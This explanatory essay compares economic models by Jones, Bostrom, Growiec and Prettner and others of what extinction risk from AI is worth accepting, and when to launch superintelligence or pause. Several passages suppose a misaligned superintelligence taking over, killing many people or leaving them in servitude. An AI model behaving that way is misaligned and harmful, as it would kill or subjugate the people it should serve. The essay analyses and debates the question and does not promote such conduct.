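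Jones argues that the population growth is not essential, and gives an example without it in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed span, and nothing is discounted. Doubling the lifespan then justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%.

Longer lives affect the result of Jones's formula only through population growth, which is births minus deaths. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population followed its old path, the 29% in the table would fall back to 4.9%. The 29% would still hold if the formula were read as describing the prospects of one living person who discounts the future at 1% a year. How to use the formula therefore depends on whether the reader is counting longer lives or more lives.

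In *Modifying Jones' “AI Dilemma” Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of valuing population when AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk of extinction was 52% if every additional person counted in full, but only 8% if additional people counted for less as the population grew.

Jones later treated this differently. By April 2024, when Houlden summarised the paper, the second model had two discount rates, one that people apply to their own future and one that the planner applies to later generations. If people discount their own future at 1% a year, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of undiscounted utility with a 1% death rate, and 66.7 years with a 0.5% death rate. The break-even extinction risk for longer life alone is then 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, however much weight the planner gives to later generations, because that weight applies equally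 to both sides of the comparison.

The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Slides from a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), cite it and restate its findings that the acceptable extinction risk is 33% with log utility, and 25% with γ = 3 and mortality halved, even if the planner does not discount later generations. The slides do not include the result above 90%, which is best treated as a quirk of the 2023 version. For wealth alone, they give "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9% in the 2023 table. Giving more weight to later generations would lower the γ = 2 figure in this way.

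### Which curvature is right

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the break-even risk for wealth by a factor of seven, so the evidence about γ matters a lot. Most of that evidence comes from studies of how people save and handle financial risk. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, surveys such studies and uses a value of 1.5, and harsimony uses the same number.

Evidence on how the value of a statistical life changes with income points the other way. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed examined this evidence in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, which discusses a later paper by Jones. In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of life by (γ + 1/v) percent. Studies find a rise of between 0.5% and 1%. Since 1/v is about 0.17, γ would have to lie between about 0.3 and 0.8.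 With γ = 2, people who became twice as rich should be willing to pay more than four times as much for a year of life, but the studies suggest they would pay between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

Using Lashkari's range in Jones's second model gives an absurd result. At 10% growth and r = 2%, total utility with AI is infinite for any γ of 0.8 or below, so the planner accepts any extinction risk short of certainty. Much of the absurdity comes from assuming that 10% growth continues forever. After 500 years, consumption would be about 5 billion trillion times today's level, and when γ is low, the utility from such impossibly high consumption dominates the total. When γ = 2, it hardly matters, because utility gets close to its upper limit within decades.

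These studies observe people choosing between somewhat different incomes and very small risks of death, so they cannot measure how much better life would be at a thousand times today's consumption, which is what the log and γ = 2 planners disagree about. Growiec and Prettner also warn that γ serves several purposes at once, and the value that describes how people spread their spending over a lifetime need not describe how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A value of about 2 seems more sensible for this purpose, mainly because lower values lead people to risk everyone's life for wealth they could barely use. But that is a judgement about what wealth is good for, which Jones's model takes as an input.

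People also differ in how much risk they would accept. In his slides, next to the 33% figure for log utility, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. Under the same formula, poorer people would accept more risk than rich people because they benefit more from extra consumption.

### A stricter answer, and where it comes from

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports a far lower tolerance than Jones does. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, its planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and later discussion have 0.28%.) With log utility and the other inputs unchanged, the planner accepts 45%.

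The low figure comes mainly from the high value placed on life. It owes little to γ = 1.5, which lies between two of Jones's own values. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and measure today's consumption against that level, rather than basing the value of life on what people pay to avoid danger. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. If consumption is $40,000 a year, the remaining life of a 40-year-old would be worth nearly $700 million, roughly 70 times the figure American regulators use.

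If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same discount rate, growth rates and γ give a break-even risk of about 16%. The 0.28% figure therefore comes from placing a much higher value on life, not from a stricter calculation using the same evidence. Someone might defend that value by arguing that existing estimates badly undervalue life, but would then have to explain why people accept ordinary risks for so little money.

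Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that persist after launch, which Jones's second model omits. In one case, the annual risk rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum, and their planner with γ = 1.5 tolerates a maximum of only about 0.009% a year. With Jones's value of life, a planner could tolerate a constant annual risk of roughly 0.5%. In another case, the risk rises with the logarithm of consumption without limit. Extinction is then eventually certain, and at γ = 1.5 the planner essentially never builds the AI.

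### Extinction and individual death

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that accounting for this difference could lower the acceptable risk. Lashkari raises the same doubt.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains one reason for the difference. Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying from other causes and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. Someone who cares only about living longer can expect about 91 more years, and doubling the extinction risk cuts that to 83. But for someone who cares about their family line, births can replace deaths. If they keep the family's size steady, only extinction can end the line, after 1,000 years on average, and doubling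 the extinction risk cuts that to 500.

Setting the value of death at zero has a similar effect, because extinction then counts only as the loss of the years people would have lived. A planner who also cared about the loss of human culture could add a penalty for extinction. A penalty equal to the entire value of the future without AI would lower the break-even risk for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 2.5%. The model also omits futures worse than death and takeovers that leave people alive but powerless.

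Lashkari suggests that a planner who cannot trust any single estimate of the risk might judge each option by the worst plausible estimate. In Jones's simple model, such a planner who thought the annual risk was between 1% and 2% would use 2% and leave the AI off, even with log utility.

### When the alternative is neither safe nor stagnant

Jones's simple model compares AI with a world where living standards never rise again. Houlden let ordinary growth of 2% continue whenever the AI was off, and spread the risk over the years in which it ran. With γ close to 1, these changes reduced the best running time from 37 years to 15 and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk, the planner in Jones's simple model runs the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%, but in Houlden's version never turns it on at ordinary discount rates. The second model is the better guide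 here, because it includes ordinary growth from the start.

Both models still assume that the world without AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also argue that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage.

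The effect on break-even risk can be large. If the world without AI has a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a successful AI would remove it, the break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, with γ = 2 and no medical gains. Growiec and Prettner doubt that background risk is anywhere near that high. They expect humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and they think nuclear and biological weapons shorten that by perhaps a factor of ten or a hundred. They also point out that AI could make those weapons more dangerous. Also, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case in the earlier version is for speeding up technology in general, so it gives less support to rushing the one technology that might kill everyone at launch.

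The planner might also wait until AI is safer. Jones mentions this option but does not model it. Houlden first modeled a six-month pause that reduced the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30% a year. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, because it delayed the growth. It helped only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction.

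Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the annual risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original results favoured such pauses only at low values of γ. In August 2025 Houlden corrected the code, which had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. After the correction, pausing was optimal in more cases. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the best pause is about 14 years.

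Jones's break-even risk compares launching AI now with never launching it, so a launch can pass his test and still be a mistake if waiting would make it safer. In his case with γ = 2 and longer lives, the break-even risk is 29%. If launching now carries a 20% risk, its expected utility is 0.8 × 458, or about 366, compared with 325 from never building AI. But if ten years of safety research would halve the risk to 10%, waiting and then launching would give about 394. Bostrom also includes safety progress in his model of when to launch, though he counts only people who are alive now.

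## Weighing longer lives for people alive now

Jones weighs wealth and health together, but Bostrom begins with health alone. He asks whether launching a superintelligence would give people alive now more years of life on average. On his simplest assumptions it would, even if the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Much of the criticism of his paper focused on that figure, which applies only when the choice is between launching now and never launching. Most of the paper considers a third option, waiting while researchers make the technology safer, and the same assumptions then justify far less risk.

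### The 97% figure

Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop rejuvenation medicine, which would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

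If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people can already expect.

The general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then beats never launching when

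x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

When the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If AI cured some diseases but did not stop ageing, and so raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter read it that way, and he replied that saying so could be highly misleading. The formula shows only that life expectancy rises. It does not account for who gets the extra years, and it counts the thousandth year as worth as much as the tenth. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though the flip would leave their life expectancy unchanged.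 The misreading is understandable, however, because the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

The 97% is the tolerable probability of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since such a system might not kill everyone. That would be right only if many of the survivors also got the long lives. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill half of all people in expectation. If it did, and the survivors lived only their ordinary 40 more years, average remaining life expectancy would fall to 20 years.

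### When to launch

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million in each year of delay. In Bostrom's model, each of those deaths is as great a loss as a death in a failed launch. Anyone who survives until a successful launch gets the 1,400 years of life, whatever their age, so an 85-year-old who dies the month before loses as much as a child would.

Waiting also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. A simplified rule shows how the two effects balance. It ignores discounting and the value of life before the launch, so all that counts is whether a person lives to see a launch that succeeds. Let p be the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, m the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, and k the rate at which safety research reduces p. The effects of waiting one more year are then roughly:

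- **Loss:** a fraction m of people die, and each of them would have had a 1 − p chance of a long life. The loss is m × (1 − p).
- **Gain:** the risk at launch falls by k × p.

Waiting makes sense while the gain is larger. The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

p = m/(m + k)

A life expectancy of 40 years means m is 2.5%. If research removes about 10% of the remaining risk each year, taking it from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%, k is 0.105 and the launch should wait until the risk falls to 19%, which takes about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, k is 0.69 and the launch should wait until the risk falls to 3.5%, which takes just under four years starting from 50%.

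As with Jones's break-even risk, a launch can pass the 97% test and still come too soon. Launching at a 50% risk of extinction would give people 700 years on average, but waiting about nine years would give them around 900.

Bostrom's own formula keeps the value of life before the launch, which makes the threshold (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). With research removing 10% of the risk each year, that is 18.6% instead of 19%. His waiting times, for different starting risks and rates of progress, include these:

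| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

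(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, a misprint that a commenter found by recalculating it.)

When the starting risk is high, slow progress in safety research leads to the longest waits. Fast progress lowers the risk sooner, and with almost no progress there is little to gain by waiting. If the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, waiting another year lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, but the loss from people dying before the launch is 1.25 points. Under the model, it is therefore better to launch immediately, with an even chance of killing everyone. Someone who finds that monstrous could still accept the arithmetic and reject the premise that nothing could speed up safety research.

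If the model recommends a three-year delay today, it will recommend a shorter one next year, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime. One commenter thought it would recommend three years again if next year's population had the same life expectancy, and so postpone the launch forever. Real people might still procrastinate. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

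A more serious problem is that the model's death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.76%, or 62 million deaths a year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it has too many people dying early, when most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age. The true rate for this group will rise as its members age, but 1% is a reasonable rough figure for the next couple of decades. At that rate, the simplified rule gives a launch at 9% risk instead of 19%, and a wait of about 17 years if the risk starts at 50%. So even someone who cares only about living people's lifespans has reason to wait nearly twice as long as the model suggests.

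People also disagree about whether a death from delay is as bad as a death from the launch. One commenter argued that a government that blocks medical progress by pausing AI harms patients, just as someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another replied that the disease killed the patients, who only missed a benefit. In the simplified rule, if a death caused by the launch counts as w times as bad as a death from ordinary causes, the threshold becomes m/(m + k) divided by w. Someone who considers a death from the launch ten times as bad would launch at a risk of 1.9% instead of 19%, after waiting about 31 years instead of nine.

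### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The table shows their effects when the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of it a year. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and most of the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
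|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Also discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Also life after launch twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Also extra years worth less and less | 61% | 21% | 8.4 years |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years today, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. A 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, and the limit drops from 97% to 44%. A limit above 90% requires a discount rate below about 0.2% a year. At such rates, a year of life a century from now counts at least four-fifths as much as one today.

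The better life after the launch would be, the earlier it makes sense to launch, but only up to a point. Once the benefit is large enough, only the chance of getting it matters, and waiting improves that chance. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better than life now, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and research that removes 10% of the risk each year.

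A higher discount rate can delay or hasten the launch, depending on how much better life would become. If the only benefit is longer life, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life would also be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

The last row of the table addresses the coin flip. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical figure from health economics. (It has the same mathematical form as Jones's γ, but describes how fast extra life, rather than extra consumption, loses value.) With this curvature, doubling someone's lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the person would accept at most a 40% chance of death for it. The effect on timing is modest. The risk at launch falls from 25% to 21%, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks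 a sensible limit is 1%.

Health economists estimate this curvature from how people value lives of ordinary length, so applying it to 1,400 years is a long extrapolation. Some people may feel that a life is complete at around seventy and that further years add little. If they are right, the benefit shrinks and the best launch date moves considerably later. Bostrom thinks the feeling comes from the illness and loneliness that old age brings now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the life they have left, but weaker evidence of how they would value more years after living for centuries.

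### Why Bostrom favours speed and then a short pause

Bostrom next drops the model's assumptions that safety research improves the odds at a steady rate and that a superintelligence is ready to launch today. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easier problems.

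In one of his scenarios AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. When AGI arrives, the rate of progress changes as follows:

1. For 0.3 years, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
2. For the next year, it removes 25%.
3. For five years after that, it removes 5% a year.
4. From then on, it removes 2% a year.

The first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by about 48%, while the five years before it cut the risk by only 23%. A year of waiting therefore reduces the risk far more just after AGI arrives than before. If the risk today is 20% or 50%, and the speed of development could also be controlled, the best plan is to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule. If the risk today is 80% or more, it is better to use the full five years and then pause for another two to six.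 Bostrom's general preference, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

The short pause results largely from the numbers Bostrom chose. The recommended pauses in his scenarios are very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when his assumed phases end. He gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but no measurements of how fast it would be or how long it would last. If the fast phase lasted five years instead of one, the best pause could be much longer. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

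A short pause can also leave a great deal of risk. If AGI arrived today with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and progress then followed the four steps above, the optimal launch date in the model would be 1.3 years away, when the risk would still be 26%. Whether a brief pause before deployment is cautious depends on the risk that remains at the end of it.

Developers may not know how risky their system is. In another version, they consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone has an 80% chance of passing each test. These tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

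Even these crude tests help. When AGI is available now and progress follows the four steps, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years, with an average risk of 23% at launch. With tests, developers wait about five years on average and launch at 21% risk, going sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. If progress stays faster for longer, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let developers stop waiting. Bostrom concludes that developers need a policy for responding to evidence more than they need a launch date. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

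The length of the pause also depends on conditions during it. Systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If the yearly risk of death doubled once AGI became available, most of the pauses would be shorter. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Whether expected years of life are the right measure

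The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that disclaimers of this kind are enough. He counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, and was shocked to find him arguing mostly for haste. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could promote the claim that humanity should hurry, then retreat to the claim that it should hurry if nothing mattered except the lifespans of people alive now.

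The paper gives Haggstrom some grounds for this. It clearly states that it considers only people alive now, and repeats this at the start of its conclusion, but the conclusion also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence without attaching that condition. The version on Bostrom's website says it is "clear" that life expectancy would be higher if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version says only that this is "plausible". But Haggstrom makes the paper sound more reckless than it is when he points out that it sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk, because it does so only if safety research achieves nothing.

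Haggstrom's stronger objection is that the models measure well-being and leave out most of what people want. He expects ordinary people would think it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were ill or thought about it for longer. But if he is right, launching AI for their benefit at a 20% risk would be extremely paternalistic. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

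The researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected on the forum that a count of life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's standpoint as correct, only as a possible part of a more complex view. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the two might roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs its own analysis, which the paper leaves for another time.

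That omission has a large effect on the results. A commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Waiting many years past the best date for a selfish person is therefore not much worse for that person, and a little concern for anything beyond one's own lifespan is enough to justify a much safer launch.

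### The dispute over footnote 21

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would call an atrocity. The commenter added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, since the 3% who survive in the first case could rebuild.

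Bostrom answered that the simple model was never meant to settle what is acceptable. He thought there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes match. Killing people at random would also leave people with very unequal lives, which many consider bad in itself.

The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 5% of it a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. By the model's own measure, launching at that risk is equivalent to killing 32% of humanity to give everyone else a longer life.

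Bostrom is right that the two cases differ morally. Suppose a ship carrying 100 people is sinking slowly. The captain can steer for land through a storm that has a 10% chance of drowning everyone, or throw ten people overboard so that the other 90 are certain to survive. Each choice has ten expected deaths, but most people would steer into the storm, where everyone shares the danger and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. A person can therefore reject the lottery and still favour a launch.

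The commenter is right about the models, though. They give the storm and the drownings the same score, so they must be missing something that most people consider decisive. They can be used to show that a launch date is bad even for the people it is supposed to benefit, but not that a launch is acceptable because life expectancy would rise.

### Doubts about 1,400-year lives

Several commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point. One commenter argued that with a lifespan of a million or a billion years, launching immediately would be the best choice under the model in nearly every case. This is true when the alternative is never launching, where the acceptable risk would approach 100%, but not in the timing model. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, extending life from 1,400 years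 to a billion raises the threshold for immediate launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

A much shorter lifespan would lower the threshold and lengthen the wait. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be nearly 20 years. At 100 years, the threshold would be about 12% and the wait 14 years. The case for launching at 19% therefore holds if AI would largely end ageing, even if the exact lifespan is uncertain, but it is considerably weaker if AI would only be very good at treating disease.

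The models also assume that everyone gets the new medicine. One commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would, in which case average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If instead a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, a successful launch would raise the average to 176 years, so launching would increase average life expectancy at any extinction risk below 77%. But that average cannot justify the launch to the other nine-tenths, who would face the same risk without any gain in lifespan.

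Another commenter objected that some outcomes could be worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, and the medicine that extended good lives could also extend terrible ones. Bostrom's models assume that everyone dies if a launch fails, and they assign a value of zero from then on. If some failures instead produced 1,400-year lives as bad as the successful ones were good, each percentage point of probability of that outcome would cancel the value of a percentage point of probability of success. Even a fairly small chance of such lives would lower the acceptable risk of extinction.

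### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence is the only way for people alive now to avoid dying of old age. If some other treatment slowed ageing, they would lose less by waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk from AI could be minimal. Under the simplified rule, if the yearly risk of death were 0.25% instead of 2.5% and research removed 10% of the AI risk each year, the time to launch would be in roughly 30 years, when the AI risk had fallen to about 2%.

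He also models a case in which the death rate falls suddenly to the level superintelligence would bring, as soon as AGI becomes available. If AGI exists now with a 50% risk and progress follows the four steps described earlier, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a discount rate of 3%. At a rate of 1.5%, it grows to about 15 years. An eventual launch can still make sense in this model because life after it would be better as well as longer.

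Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter objected that the paper examines the pace of safety research in detail but treats the most promising alternative as a side case. The main tables assume that the death rate never falls before the launch. The objection is fair, since changing that assumption can lengthen the wait from nine years to thirty. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that progress so far has been slow.

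Another possibility is cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. A commenter pointed out that the arithmetic behind the 97% figure also supports cryonics. Even a 3% chance of a 1,400-year life would make preservation worth trying, and a failure would not kill anyone else. Preservation would also reduce the harm of delay, because some of the people who died while waiting might later be revived. Bostrom thinks there is at least a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough. He thinks the main obstacle is social, since hardly anyone signs up.

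AI that falls short of superintelligence might also speed up longevity research. Bostrom takes this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible, so that people have the most capable medical AI to use during it. That makes sense if developers can build such systems without coming close to building dangerous ones. But those systems might then provide much of the extra life attributed to superintelligence in the 97% figure, and people would have less reason to accept a high risk for the rest.

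## Counting the people who could live in the future

On the impersonal view, people who could live in the future also matter, so extinction is a far greater loss than the 8.2 billion lives in Bostrom's timing models. This view can lower the highest extinction risk at which launching superintelligence makes sense from about 19% to about 1%. The 1% figure depends heavily on how likely humanity is to go extinct without superintelligence, which nobody knows well.

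### Ten million years of delay

The best-known argument for giving extinction this much weight also comes from Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began by estimating how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the stars:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars.
2. Advanced technology could extract about 10^42 computer operations per second from each star.
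3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, so the computers around one star could run 10^42/10^17 = 10^25 simulated human minds.
4. All the stars together could run 10^13 × 10^25 = 10^38 minds at once.
5. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

Some people doubt that simulated minds count, so Bostrom repeated the estimate with 10 billion biological humans around each star. On this estimate, each second of delay prevents more than 10^13 lives.

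Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could plausibly speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10 million years of it on average. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, or more if the future is longer.

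This result depends only on how long the future lasts, because the number of stars multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. If people never left Earth and humanity lasted another million years at a steady population, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay. If humanity could expect only 1,000 more years, it would be worth ten. Most of the argument therefore does not depend on space settlement.

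Bostrom's 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seemed to Haggstrom. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about living people must weigh those people's deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, whereas anyone who counts all possible lives equally should always choose safety over speed.

### Why the acceptable risk is not zero

If nobody builds superintelligence, a war or an engineered pandemic could still end humanity. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and would last about 1,000 years on average. Suppose a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers and let humanity last a billion years. Launching it would then give humanity a longer expected future than never launching it, at any extinction risk below 99.9999%. This figure is the impersonal counterpart of Bostrom's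 97%, and both are equally misleading because they leave out the option of waiting.

In 2021 Binder published what Bostrom calls a minimalist model of that option. Humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, everyone dies. Humanity faces the background risk every year until the launch. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so pleasures and deaths during the wait don't count.

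Another year of waiting helps if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. This leads to the same launch rule as before, with the yearly risk of extinction, b, in place of the yearly risk of an individual's death:

p = b/(b + k)

If b is 0.1% and research removes 10% of the launch risk each year (k = 0.105), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes 38 years instead of nine.

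Binder warned that a government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. By the same rule, a government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch advanced AI once the risk fell to 8.7%. He inferred that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for humanity. But within the model, the government would eventually have launched at 8.7% without the technique. Publishing it adds danger only if the delay without it would have given others time to stop the launch or make it safer still.

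### Estimates of the background risk

The illustrative 0.1% a year is close to what Toby Ord's estimates imply for all existential risks except AI. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists Ord's other figures, which are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, about 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity, and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias. These add up to about 9% over the century, or just under 0.1% a year.

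Most of that 9% comes from the most speculative categories. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only 0.3% a century. Ord said each number could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thought even that was too certain. If the total is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the launch threshold could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.8%.

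Ord's estimates cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. These outcomes matter on the impersonal view because they too would destroy the future, but anyone who includes them in the background risk should also include them in the launch risk.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%. These forecasts include extinction caused by AI, so the risk without AI must be lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that puts the combined risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, even lower, at less than one in 870,000 a year.

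The table applies the launch rule to these figures. The waits assume a launch risk of 50% today.

| Background risk | Per year | Launch at, if research removes 10% of the risk a year | Wait | Launch at, if research removes 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 102 years | 0.006% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years | 0.15% |
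| Superforecasters, all causes | 0.013% | 0.12% | 57 years | 0.6% |
| Experts, all causes | 0.08% | 0.7% | 40 years | 3.8% |
| Illustrative figure | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 4.7% |
| A very dangerous century | 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 33% |

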